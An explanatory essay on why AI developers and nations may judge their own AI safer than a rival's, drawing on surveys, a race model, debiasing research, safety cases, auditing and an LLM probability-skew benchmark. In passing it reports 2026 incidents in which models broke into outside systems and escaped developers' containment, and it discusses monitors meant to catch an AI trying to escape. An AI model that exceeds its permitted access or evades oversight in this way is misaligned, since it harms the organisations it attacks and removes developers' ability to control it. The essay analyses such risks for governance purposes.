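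Half of each laboratory's staff will have joined because they put its risk at 10% and the other's at 30%. The other half rated the two equally, at 20% on average. The average estimates will be:

**own laboratory: ½ × 10% + ½ × 20% = 15%**

**other laboratory: ½ × 30% + ½ × 20% = 25%**

Each staff will rate its own laboratory 10 points safer than the other, although the two are equally dangerous. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because people also choose jobs for the pay and the work. Founders may be an extreme case, since few people would start a new AI company for safety reasons if they trusted the existing ones. A company will also seem more confident after its most worried employees resign. But Anthropic and OpenAI still employ doubters, if Mills's sources are right.

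Private information could also make staff trust their own company more, because they know their colleagues and have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't. But they also see failures that outsiders don't, so if control is as poor across the industry as the 2026 incidents suggest, they should tend to think a rival is safer, like the operators of the hypothetical plants. If they think the opposite, they may be relying on their colleagues' good intentions, much as drivers may rely on their own good intentions.

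### Nobody has measured the gap

No published study seems to have measured the own-other gap among AI developers. That would require asking people who build advanced AI to estimate the chance of the same accident at their own company and at a named rival. Surveys have mostly measured how dangerous AI researchers think AI is in general, and the founders' emails and insiders' warnings contain very few comparable numbers.

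In a 2024 survey, researchers trusted their own use of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, more than their peers' use, as one would expect from self-serving bias. But they were judging how people used a tool, not whether its makers could control it. They may also have known that they checked the tool's answers carefully without knowing whether their peers did. And the models of 2024 were much less able to act on their own than today's. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic would now judge the risk of losing control of a system.

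## Judging countries' trust in their own AI and fear of a rival's

Pollsters have come closer to measuring the own-other gap for countries than anyone has for AI companies. In 2025 and 2026 they asked people in more than two dozen countries how much they trusted their own country, the United States and China with AI. People usually trusted their own country more. But the polls mostly asked about the kind of trust involved in giving a chatbot personal data. Someone can distrust a Chinese chatbot in this way without thinking that Chinese engineers are more likely to lose control of it.

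### Whose models people trust

In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reported net trust scores, the percentage of people who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China −8.

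Japan's score probably reflects people's good opinion of the country rather than their judgment of particular models. American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading models, and few people in Nigeria or Poland are likely to have used a Japanese one.

Public First didn't poll anyone in China, so China's score lacks the home support that America's presumably includes. This can't explain much of the 24-point difference between the two scores. If the scores are simple averages across the 15 countries, adding China as a sixteenth country would raise its score only from −8 to about −4, even if Chinese respondents gave their own models +60.

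In 11 of the 15 countries polled, including Canada, Britain and France, people tended to say China was ahead in AI. Among Americans, 51% said the United States was ahead and 24% said China. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead.

The American answer was closer to the truth. On hard tests, the best American models still led the best Chinese ones by a few percentage points, though the lead had shrunk. People can give an answer that flatters their country because it is correct, so the American answer may not reflect national vanity, even though it looks that way.

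Distrust of foreign models seems to be mostly about privacy and foreign influence. The Next Web reported that 19% of non-Americans distrusted American models, but that most of those who did were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Over 75% of the people polled thought it mattered that their data stayed within national borders. Keeping data there might protect a German's medical records from a foreign government, but it wouldn't stop an AI in California from escaping its developers' control.

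Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported that losing control of AI was among the most common fears in the poll, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". They were describing AI in general, so their answers don't show whether they expected AI to take control at home or abroad. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* quotes Public First as finding majority support in nearly every country for a pause on AI development. People who thought only foreign AI was dangerous would have little reason to want a pause, unless they expected a pause to hold back mainly other countries.

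### Whose government people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* describes a larger survey of about 32,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025. Respondents said whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The survey didn't include China either.

| Who would regulate AI | Who answered | Share who trust them |
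|---|---|---|
| Own country | Indians | 89% |
| Own country | Indonesians | 74% |
| Own country | Israelis | 72% |
| Own country | Americans | 44% |
| Own country | Greeks | 22% |
| European Union | Median of the countries surveyed | 53% |
| United States | Median of the countries surveyed | 37% |
| China | Median of the countries surveyed | 27% |

Most people trusted their own country, but Greeks overwhelmingly didn't, and slightly more Americans distrusted theirs (47%) than trusted it. American trust was even lower in a different survey, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), where only 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share of any country in the survey, against an average of 54%. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, is therefore one of the clearest exceptions to the pattern of trusting one's own side.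 Americans may still think their companies are safer than China's, since people can distrust their government but think highly of their country's engineers.

Preferring one's own regulator also isn't necessarily a bias. Two rivals can't both have the safer technology, but an Indian who trusts India to regulate AI and an Israeli who trusts Israel can both be right, because each government answers to its own citizens and has more reason to protect them than to protect foreigners.

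When asked whether they trusted a country to regulate AI, many people seem to have judged its politicians. Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Both groups were considering the same AI companies and laws, so most of the 18-point difference probably reflects their opinions of the Trump administration, which was then two months old. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern abroad, where people's trust in China or the United States to regulate AI closely followed their general opinion of that country. In Indonesia and South Africa, where people viewed China more favourably than the United States, they were more likely to trust China to regulate AI.

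### Weapons and the enemy

Researchers have tested more directly whether people support military AI more when a rival may develop it. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans. Participants were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, when they heard that other countries or armed groups might develop them. In a 2018 Brookings Institution poll, 30% of American internet users supported developing AI for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were already doing so.

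These are old results about a technology that hardly existed at the time. They also measure what people will accept, which can differ from how dangerous they think the technology is, as with Starr's voluntary risks. An American could believe that her country's autonomous weapons would malfunction as often as Russia's and still want them, so that Russia isn't the only country that has them.

In a newer experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues told people about the risk of hitting the wrong target and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk, but that the enemy's identity had no significant effect on their support for autonomous weapons.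 Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

This doesn't contradict the earlier American results. Horowitz and Brookings varied whether an adversary might have the weapons, while Rosendorf and colleagues varied whom the weapons would be used against. None of them asked people whether an enemy's weapons were more likely to go wrong than their own country's.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

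The researchers expected people who distrusted the major powers to support military AI more, since they would feel more threatened. In most cases the link was weak or absent. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but the predicted difference between complete trust and complete distrust was only about 0.3 points. Trust in China had no clear link to support anywhere, including in the United States and Taiwan. Fear of China doesn't seem to explain which members of the public support military AI, even though American leaders often cite China as a reason to build AI quickly.

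People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful, expect other states to build it, and conclude that their own military needs it too. They also suggest that these people may simply think AI matters a great deal, for good and ill. If the first explanation is right, people can support an arms race without trusting their own country's AI more than a rival's, because they may think both are dangerous but not want their country to be the one without it.

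### People nearer to the decisions

Officials' views matter more than the public's because members of the public don't run laboratories or command armies. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The median respondent had ten years of government experience, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

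When the practitioners ranked the threats that advanced AI poses to the United States, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while only 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Like the OpenAI founders' fear of Hassabis, the fear of adversaries is mainly about their intentions, and it doesn't mean the practitioners think a rival is worse at controlling AI.

They also weren't confident about control in general. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They gave these estimates before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, so they weren't reacting to it.

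That figure covers AI as a whole, so it can't reveal a difference between how practitioners judge their own country's AI and a rival's. A practitioner who expected only Chinese laboratories to lose control could have given the same 33% answer as one who expected it only of American laboratories.

It isn't clear how bad an event the practitioners had in mind, either. Only one in four put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter must have thought that AI had a one-in-three chance or better of escaping human control within ten years, but less than a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Those people must expect most losses of control to fall short of a global catastrophe. Anyone comparing American and Chinese AI therefore needs to specify whether losing control means an agent that breaks into a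 website or one that kills millions of people.

When practitioners were asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% said it depends entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. If the 48% are right, one country might really have better safeguards than another. But each side could also assume that its own implementation will be the good one, much as Western experts assumed that their own governments could be trusted with nuclear weapons.

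The sample was small and almost entirely American, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Still, the practitioners' greatest fear about AI in nuclear command and control was an accident, so they didn't see enemies as the only danger.

### Cadets and their own side's AI

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future officers trust their own side's AI too much. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had up to ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A teammate then usually offered advice, some of it wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The teammate was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar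 age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice from the AI, share of easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Failed to follow correct advice from the AI, share of easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

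The first row includes trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

The last two rows offer more hope that training can reduce bias. Cadets responded to how much the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly did. How well a system has been tested is the right question for an officer to ask about any country's AI.

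The cadets were no better at accepting good advice, though some may just have been confident in their first answer. Wrongly rejecting a machine's advice can be as deadly as wrongly following it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

It is also hard to say why the cadets did better. They were American and took part in 2025, while the public sample was international and took part three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets' military training could plausibly explain the difference, but so could their nationality or experience with AI.

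The AI always belonged to the participant's own team. A cadet could judge it accurately and still assume that a Chinese system with the same error rate was much less reliable. A simple extension would be to tell half the cadets that Americans built a system and the other half that Chinese engineers did, then have them all estimate how often it makes mistakes. Every cadet would see the same record of right and wrong answers, so a difference between the two groups couldn't come from the system's performance.

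### Officials who fear the technology itself

Some official warnings about AI apply whoever builds it. In November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. It listed difficulty keeping AI in line with human intentions as one possible cause.

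This message differs from that of the *Global Times* article described earlier, which blamed the American fixation on China for pushing safety aside. It is good evidence that the Chinese government was willing to describe AI publicly as a danger in itself, but weaker evidence that officials worry about Chinese AI in particular. The declaration didn't single out any country's AI, so each government could take it as a warning about the others.

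American officials have been more specific about their own country's technology. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, after the Hugging Face attack a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Officials who believed that AI was dangerous only in Chinese hands would not have taken these steps, though those who did may still think Chinese AI is worse.

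### Asking about the same accident in both countries

A proper test would ask Americans and Chinese people the same question about both countries. For example, it could ask how likely it is that, within ten years, an AI system built in the United States will act against its developers' intentions, in a way they can't stop, and kill at least a thousand people. It would then ask the same about a system built in China. Separate questions would cover deliberate misuse by each government, so that people's opinions of a foreign leader aren't mistaken for opinions of that country's engineers.

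Polling both sides makes it possible to separate a preference for one's own country from a shared belief that one country is more dangerous. Suppose people in both countries add the same amount to a rival's risk because it is a rival's. Call this the home tilt. Suppose they also agree that Chinese AI is more dangerous by some amount, the shared difference. Then:

**American own-other gap = home tilt + shared difference**

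**Chinese own-other gap = home tilt − shared difference**

If Americans put the risk at 10% for American AI and 30% for Chinese AI, their gap is 20 points. If Chinese respondents put it at 15% for Chinese AI and 25% for American AI, their gap is 10 points. The home tilt is half the sum of the two gaps, or 15 points. The shared difference is half the amount by which the American gap exceeds the Chinese one, or 5 points. The home tilt would then account for three quarters of the American gap.

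This calculation fails if one country has a stronger home tilt than the other, so it would help to also ask people in third countries such as Brazil. They have no home side, so their answers would give a second estimate of the shared difference. But they might favour an ally or trading partner, and everyone could be wrong about which country is more dangerous, so the answers would still need checking against the record of accidents.

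Some of the home tilt could also arise because people hear more about their own country's safeguards. To test this, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of each sample the same detailed account of both countries' safeguards and past incidents. If the tilt were smaller in that half, the difference would probably be due to poor information. Any remaining tilt would more likely be bias, unless people had good reason to doubt the account of the other country.

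Researchers can poll people in China, as both Rosendorf and Jungherr and colleagues have done. Chinese respondents may hesitate to tell a stranger that their country's AI is dangerous, which would look the same as a bias in favor of their own country's AI, so the survey would have to protect their anonymity convincingly. Officials would be harder to recruit than the public. But American practitioners have already given numerical estimates of the chance of losing control of AI, and asking them for separate estimates for American and Chinese systems would add only a minute to the survey.

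## Correcting the comparison before acting on it

A side that thinks its rival is more dangerous than itself has a reason to race it to build powerful AI, even if racing adds some danger. How much added danger it should accept depends on how much more dangerous the rival is, so misjudging that difference can lead to a bad decision.

### What a false gap does to a decision

Suppose either of two sides could build a very powerful AI, and one of them is deciding whether to race or hold back. It cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, whoever causes it. It needs four numbers:

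- q, the chance of a catastrophe if it builds the AI itself
- r, the chance of a catastrophe if its rival does
- w, its chance of winning if it races
- s, the risk that racing adds, whoever wins, because both sides have less time for precautions

If it holds back, the rival builds the AI and the risk is r. If it races, the risk is wq + (1 − w)r + s. Racing is therefore the safer choice when:

**s < w(r − q)**

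The part in brackets is the own-other gap. A side with an even chance of winning that estimates its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 40% will accept up to 15 points of added risk. If the true risk is 30% for both, it should accept none. If it accepted nearly all 15 points, it would raise the true risk from 30% to almost 45% while believing it had slightly reduced the danger.

Here are its options if racing adds five points:

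| Choice | Risk as the biased side sees it | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back alone | 40% | 30% |
| Race | 30% | 35% |
| Both sides halt, and each can verify it | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

The biased side thinks racing is 10 points safer than holding back alone, when it is really five points more dangerous. But its bias hardly affects the case for a verified joint halt, because it puts the risk of racing at 25% + s instead of the true 30% + s and so underestimates the benefit of a halt by only five points. In this model, a low opinion of the rival's safety is a reason not to hold back alone, but not a reason to refuse a halt that both sides can verify.

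Verification matters because the bias can still favor racing if the rival might cheat. If the rival secretly builds the AI, the biased side expects a 40% risk, so it will prefer racing once it thinks cheating is more than 75% likely. An unbiased side wouldn't race even if it were certain of cheating, because racing would still increase the risk by five percentage points.

The case for a joint halt is more vulnerable to optimism about everyone's AI. If both sides put every AI's risk at 5% when it is really 30%, neither thinks its own AI is safer, so neither has a safety reason to race. But they will think a halt prevents a risk of 5% + s, when it really prevents 30% + s, and they may decide it isn't worth it. Someone who wants a joint halt should therefore worry about engineers who think the whole industry's risks are manageable, even if those engineers judge their competitors fairly.

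### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI and who would hold power. A government that fears living under a rival's rule might race even if it thought the rival's engineers were as careful as its own. The calculation also takes s as given, though the people estimating it may be underestimating q. Finally, it assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the other side does, but restraint by one might encourage restraint by the other.

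Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI companies are more likely to restrain themselves together when they trust each other, when a careful company loses little if its rivals turn out to be careless, and when everyone suffers if nobody is careful. Overestimating a rival's recklessness undermines that trust. They also noted that AI development may have no finish line, and that later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, losing the race would be less final than the calculation assumes.

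*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

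Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. For two teams whose skill varies over as wide a range as their safety can, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about skill | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
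| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Teams with no enmity take full precautions because they gain nothing by beating each other. But a team that wrongly thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's acts much as if it felt enmity. The biased side in the earlier example thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rival's has a 60% chance. Because it thinks the rival is only two thirds as likely to avoid catastrophe, it values a rival's victory about as much as a team with an enmity of one third does. When neither team knows its own skill and skill varies half as widely as safety, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25% if both teams make this mistake.

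In this model, knowing more about the teams' skill increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. The model doesn't cover exchanging evidence about safeguards, so it isn't an argument against doing that. But a safety report that also reveals how advanced a company's AI is could make a close race more dangerous.

The model also gives some support for trying to stay ahead. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a big lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But this helps only if the team is already well ahead and willing to use its lead for safety.

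A race can begin without enmity. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want the same thing, the member most optimistic about the action will tend to take it. If racing is a mistake, and each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it wise, the chance that at least one races is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

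Overconfidence makes the curse worse, and Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it is common in AI because the industry is young and has many venture-funded startups. If the five companies agreed to race only when a majority thought it wise, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 6%, assuming they judge the same question and make independent errors. If they instead voted on whether one particular company should go ahead, rivals who all thought themselves safer could block it even if it really was the safest.

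### Warnings and risk information

The easiest correction is to tell people about the risk or about their own bias, but this hasn't worked very well. In *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (2002, reprinted from 1995), Weinstein and Klein tried to reduce people's optimism by presenting information about risk factors in different ways, with little effect. A few earlier attempts persuaded people to take more precautions, but others failed to change people's risk estimates or changed them too little to affect what they did.

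One likely reason is that people can accept that a danger exists and still decide it doesn't apply to them, as the workers in the American chemical factory did after the overseas fire.

Telling people the average person's risk changes how they judge their own, though not always for the better. *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which researchers gave people figures for the average person's risk of various misfortunes. The figures were either accurate, 50% too high or 50% too low. The higher the figure people saw, the higher they rated their own risk. Those who saw the low figures still rated their own risk above those figures, so they showed no comparative optimism. They seem to have had some independent sense of their own risk.

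A company that learned its rival was safer than it had thought might therefore lower its estimates of both the rival's risk and its own. This would help it decide whether to race, since the gap between the two estimates would probably shrink. But the company might also become more relaxed about its own technology and less interested in a joint halt.

Accurate information about the rival is probably still worth more than another warning about one's own system. If developers are like the people in Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's review, r needs more correction than q.

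### Considering the opposite

Asking people to imagine they are wrong seems to work better than asking them to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposes that several biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with what they believe.

In one of their two experiments, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read studies with conflicting results about whether it deters murder. Participants told to be as unbiased as possible still thought better of the study that agreed with them. The researchers told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. A similar approach helped in the other experiment, where people were testing their first impressions of someone's personality.

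A company could apply this to both halves of the comparison by having its engineers write down how their own system might escape their control despite the safeguards, and how the rival's safeguards might succeed. Doing only the first would correct q but not r, which may be the larger error. The engineers should list ways their own precautions could fail rather than the precautions themselves, because the Marines who listed their contraceptive precautions became too optimistic about avoiding pregnancy.

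The experiments tested opinions about evidence and personality, so it is uncertain how well the method works for estimates of rare catastrophes. The method also requires sincere effort. An engineer whose job depends on the project may list three weak objections, answer them all and end up more confident. Giving the task to someone who would gain from finding a real flaw would make this less likely.

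### Starting from the record of similar cases

Someone taking the outside view starts from what happened in similar cases, which avoids arguments about the details of the current one. Most of the evidence for it comes from forecasts of when projects will finish and what they will cost.

In a study published in 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56. When asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted 49 days on average, which was closer but still too short.

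Professionals make similar errors. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 large transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. A planner can therefore add 45% to the cost forecast for a new railway without knowing what will go wrong. If new projects resemble the old ones, the corrected forecasts will be about right on average.

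The outside view also helps when comparing two AI developers. If both belong to the same group of similar cases, they start with the same estimated risk, and each has to justify any difference with evidence.

For example, suppose the record of similar technologies suggests a 30% risk for both sides, while one side's own analysis says 10% for itself and 40% for its rival. It has found that such analyses deserve only 30% of the weight:

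**own risk: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%**

**rival's risk: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% = 33%**

The gap falls from 30 points to nine, so with an even chance of winning, the side should accept at most 4.5 points of added risk from racing, instead of 15.

Choosing the cases is the hard part, because there is no record of superintelligent AIs and a developer could pick nuclear reactors or computer viruses depending on the answer it wanted. It would help to choose the cases before looking at their accident rates and to use the same ones for the developer's own technology and for others'. The 30% weight is also a guess unless someone has checked earlier analyses against what happened.

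Records of smaller failures are the most relevant evidence available. A developer planning a new test could check how often the industry's test environments, including its own, have failed to contain a model. That rate doesn't help much in estimating the chance of a global catastrophe, but it is a better starting point for estimating whether containment will hold than a description of the new safeguards.

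The outside view also can't correct an estimate that nobody sincerely believes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought many of the transport forecasts were too low because promoters wanted approval, which would also explain why the errors persisted for decades. Feynman had similar suspicions about NASA's managers.

### Exchanging places

A more direct way to check for a double standard is to ask whether the same safety evidence would satisfy us if it came from the rival. In July, for instance, Anthropic said that its models' attacks on real organisations were closer to operational failures. Its staff could have asked whether they would accept that explanation from OpenAI.

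Some experiments suggest that considering other people's perspectives reduces unrealistic optimism. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* describes a 1983 study in which Weinstein asked people to list the things that affected their chances of experiencing various events. He then showed some of them lists that other people had made, and those who saw the lists became less optimistic. People tend to give themselves credit for their precautions but forget that others take precautions too. In a later study, reading short autobiographies of people affected by a health problem reduced this self-centredness.

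Two AI developers could exchange lists of their safeguards and their reasons for trusting them. Weinstein's result suggests that each would then think less badly of the other, although his participants had no commercial reason to dismiss what they read. Each developer would also need to believe that the other's list was honest.

A company can run a version of the test without its rival's help by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for the West Point cadets. It would give all its engineers the same description of a system, but tell a random half that the system was the company's own and the rest that it was the rival's. If the first group put the chance of a serious accident at 12% and the second at 20%, the eight-point difference would be due to the name alone.

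Some of those eight points might be justified. If the rival had hidden failures before, its name would be a good reason to trust the same description less. The company should ask the engineers why they gave the figures they did, and check whether the reasons are true. Attributing the same description to a fictional third company with no reputation would show whether the engineers were being generous to their own side or harsh to the rival.

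Exchanging places makes people's judgments consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Engineers who discover they have a double standard could resolve it by accepting weak evidence of safety from everyone, but they would then underestimate the risks of other people's technology as well as their own.

### Making the argument for safety explicit

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, a developer who estimates a 2% risk has to set out each step that leads to that estimate. A sceptic can then challenge a particular step, such as the claim that a monitor would notice an AI trying to escape.

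In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff should operate them, and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves.

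By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. Both are sensible points for a review, since a safeguard that works in a sealed test environment may fail once thousands of employees are using the model.

A safety case can still fail if the people writing it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that should have revealed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He also found that QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had failed to do its job properly.

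Software can make claims look better supported than they are. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that help companies show they comply with security rules. When an employee answers one question, some of these programs copy the answer and its evidence to every related question. In a typical example with four sets of rules, one answer becomes about ten claims. If someone scans one of a product's three components and reports that the whole product is secure, every copy repeats the mistake. The paper analyses the programs' design and does not measure how often this happens. But a reader who sees ten reassuring claims in a safety case should find out how many separate observations support them.

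Engineers from a rival company could give the case a tougher reading. They might be unfair, but a specific objection is easy to check even if the critic wants the case to fail. The author would first have to remove details that could help the rival build a more powerful system.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

Outsiders don't share a company's pride in its work, so they should be less likely to overrate it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date and to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027.

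According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer's incidents. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the end of January. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

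An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the auditors' measurements. They later paid the auditors more for accurate reports.

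The auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the chance that an AI will escape control, so someone auditing an AI could more easily be generous without anyone noticing.

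If an auditor approves nearly every system, safe or unsafe, its approval is no better evidence of safety than a laboratory's praise of itself. But approval from an auditor that approved 95% of safe systems and only 20% of unsafe ones should raise a reader's confidence in a system's safety from 50% to 83%.

Insurers are a possible alternative because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, describes how insurers can monitor their customers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. If one insurer covered two developers, the difference between their premiums would give an outside estimate of how much riskier one is than the other.

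But insurers also depend on customers, and Trout reports that critics have found cases of insurers charging too little to win business, or encouraging customers to comply superficially and hide information. Insurance can also make a customer less careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. And a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so a premium may reflect little of the risk of the largest catastrophes. Trout thinks governments would have to step in, and favours a specialised insurer covering a few major developers for catastrophic risks, ideally one the developers own jointly.

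Rules for auditors could also help. OpenAI has endorsed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another to support independent safety assessments. Standards would be most useful for comparing rivals' AI if the same auditors ran the same tests on each. If every company hires its own auditor, each can trust its own and question the honesty of its rival's.

### Asking a language model

A language model might seem like a neutral judge, but its answer can depend on how someone words the question. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models from eight providers to estimate the chances of success and failure in 60 situations, such as whether someone would pass an exam. They asked the two questions separately. The answers should add up to 100%, so they defined a model's skew as:

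**skew = chance of success + chance of failure − 100%**

Cho and Koshiyama call 14 of the models optimistic, with average skews of about 4 to 17 points. They call two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, pessimistic, with negative skews of about 5 and 8 points.

A positive skew means that a model tends to overstate whichever outcome the question mentions, so "optimistic" may be the wrong word for it. A model that gives success an 80% chance and failure a 20% chance, when the true chance of each is 50%, is very optimistic but has a skew of zero.

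A model that overestimates whichever outcome it is asked about can create a false gap between a company's own risk and its rival's. Suppose two companies have identical systems, each with a 30% risk, and one company asks a model how likely its own system is to stay safe and how likely its rival's is to fail. The correct answers are 70% and 30%. A model that adds five points to each will say 75% and 35%, which implies a 25% risk for the company and a 35% risk for its rival. This 10-point gap equals the model's skew. GPT-5.4 had an average skew of 10 points. If a company had an even chance of winning and believed the gap, it would accept five points of added risk from racing.

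Asking how likely each system is to fail would largely avoid this, since the model would presumably overstate both risks by a similar amount. But the description of each system matters even more than the question. Adding one favourable sentence, such as one about a founder's experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. A company that describes its own safeguards favourably and its rival's unfavourably will probably get the gap it expects.

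Warning a model about bias works about as poorly as warning a person. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its skew fell by only about a third. The skew disappeared when they stated the true odds in the question, but then the model only had to repeat them. Nobody can supply the true odds of a catastrophe that has never happened.

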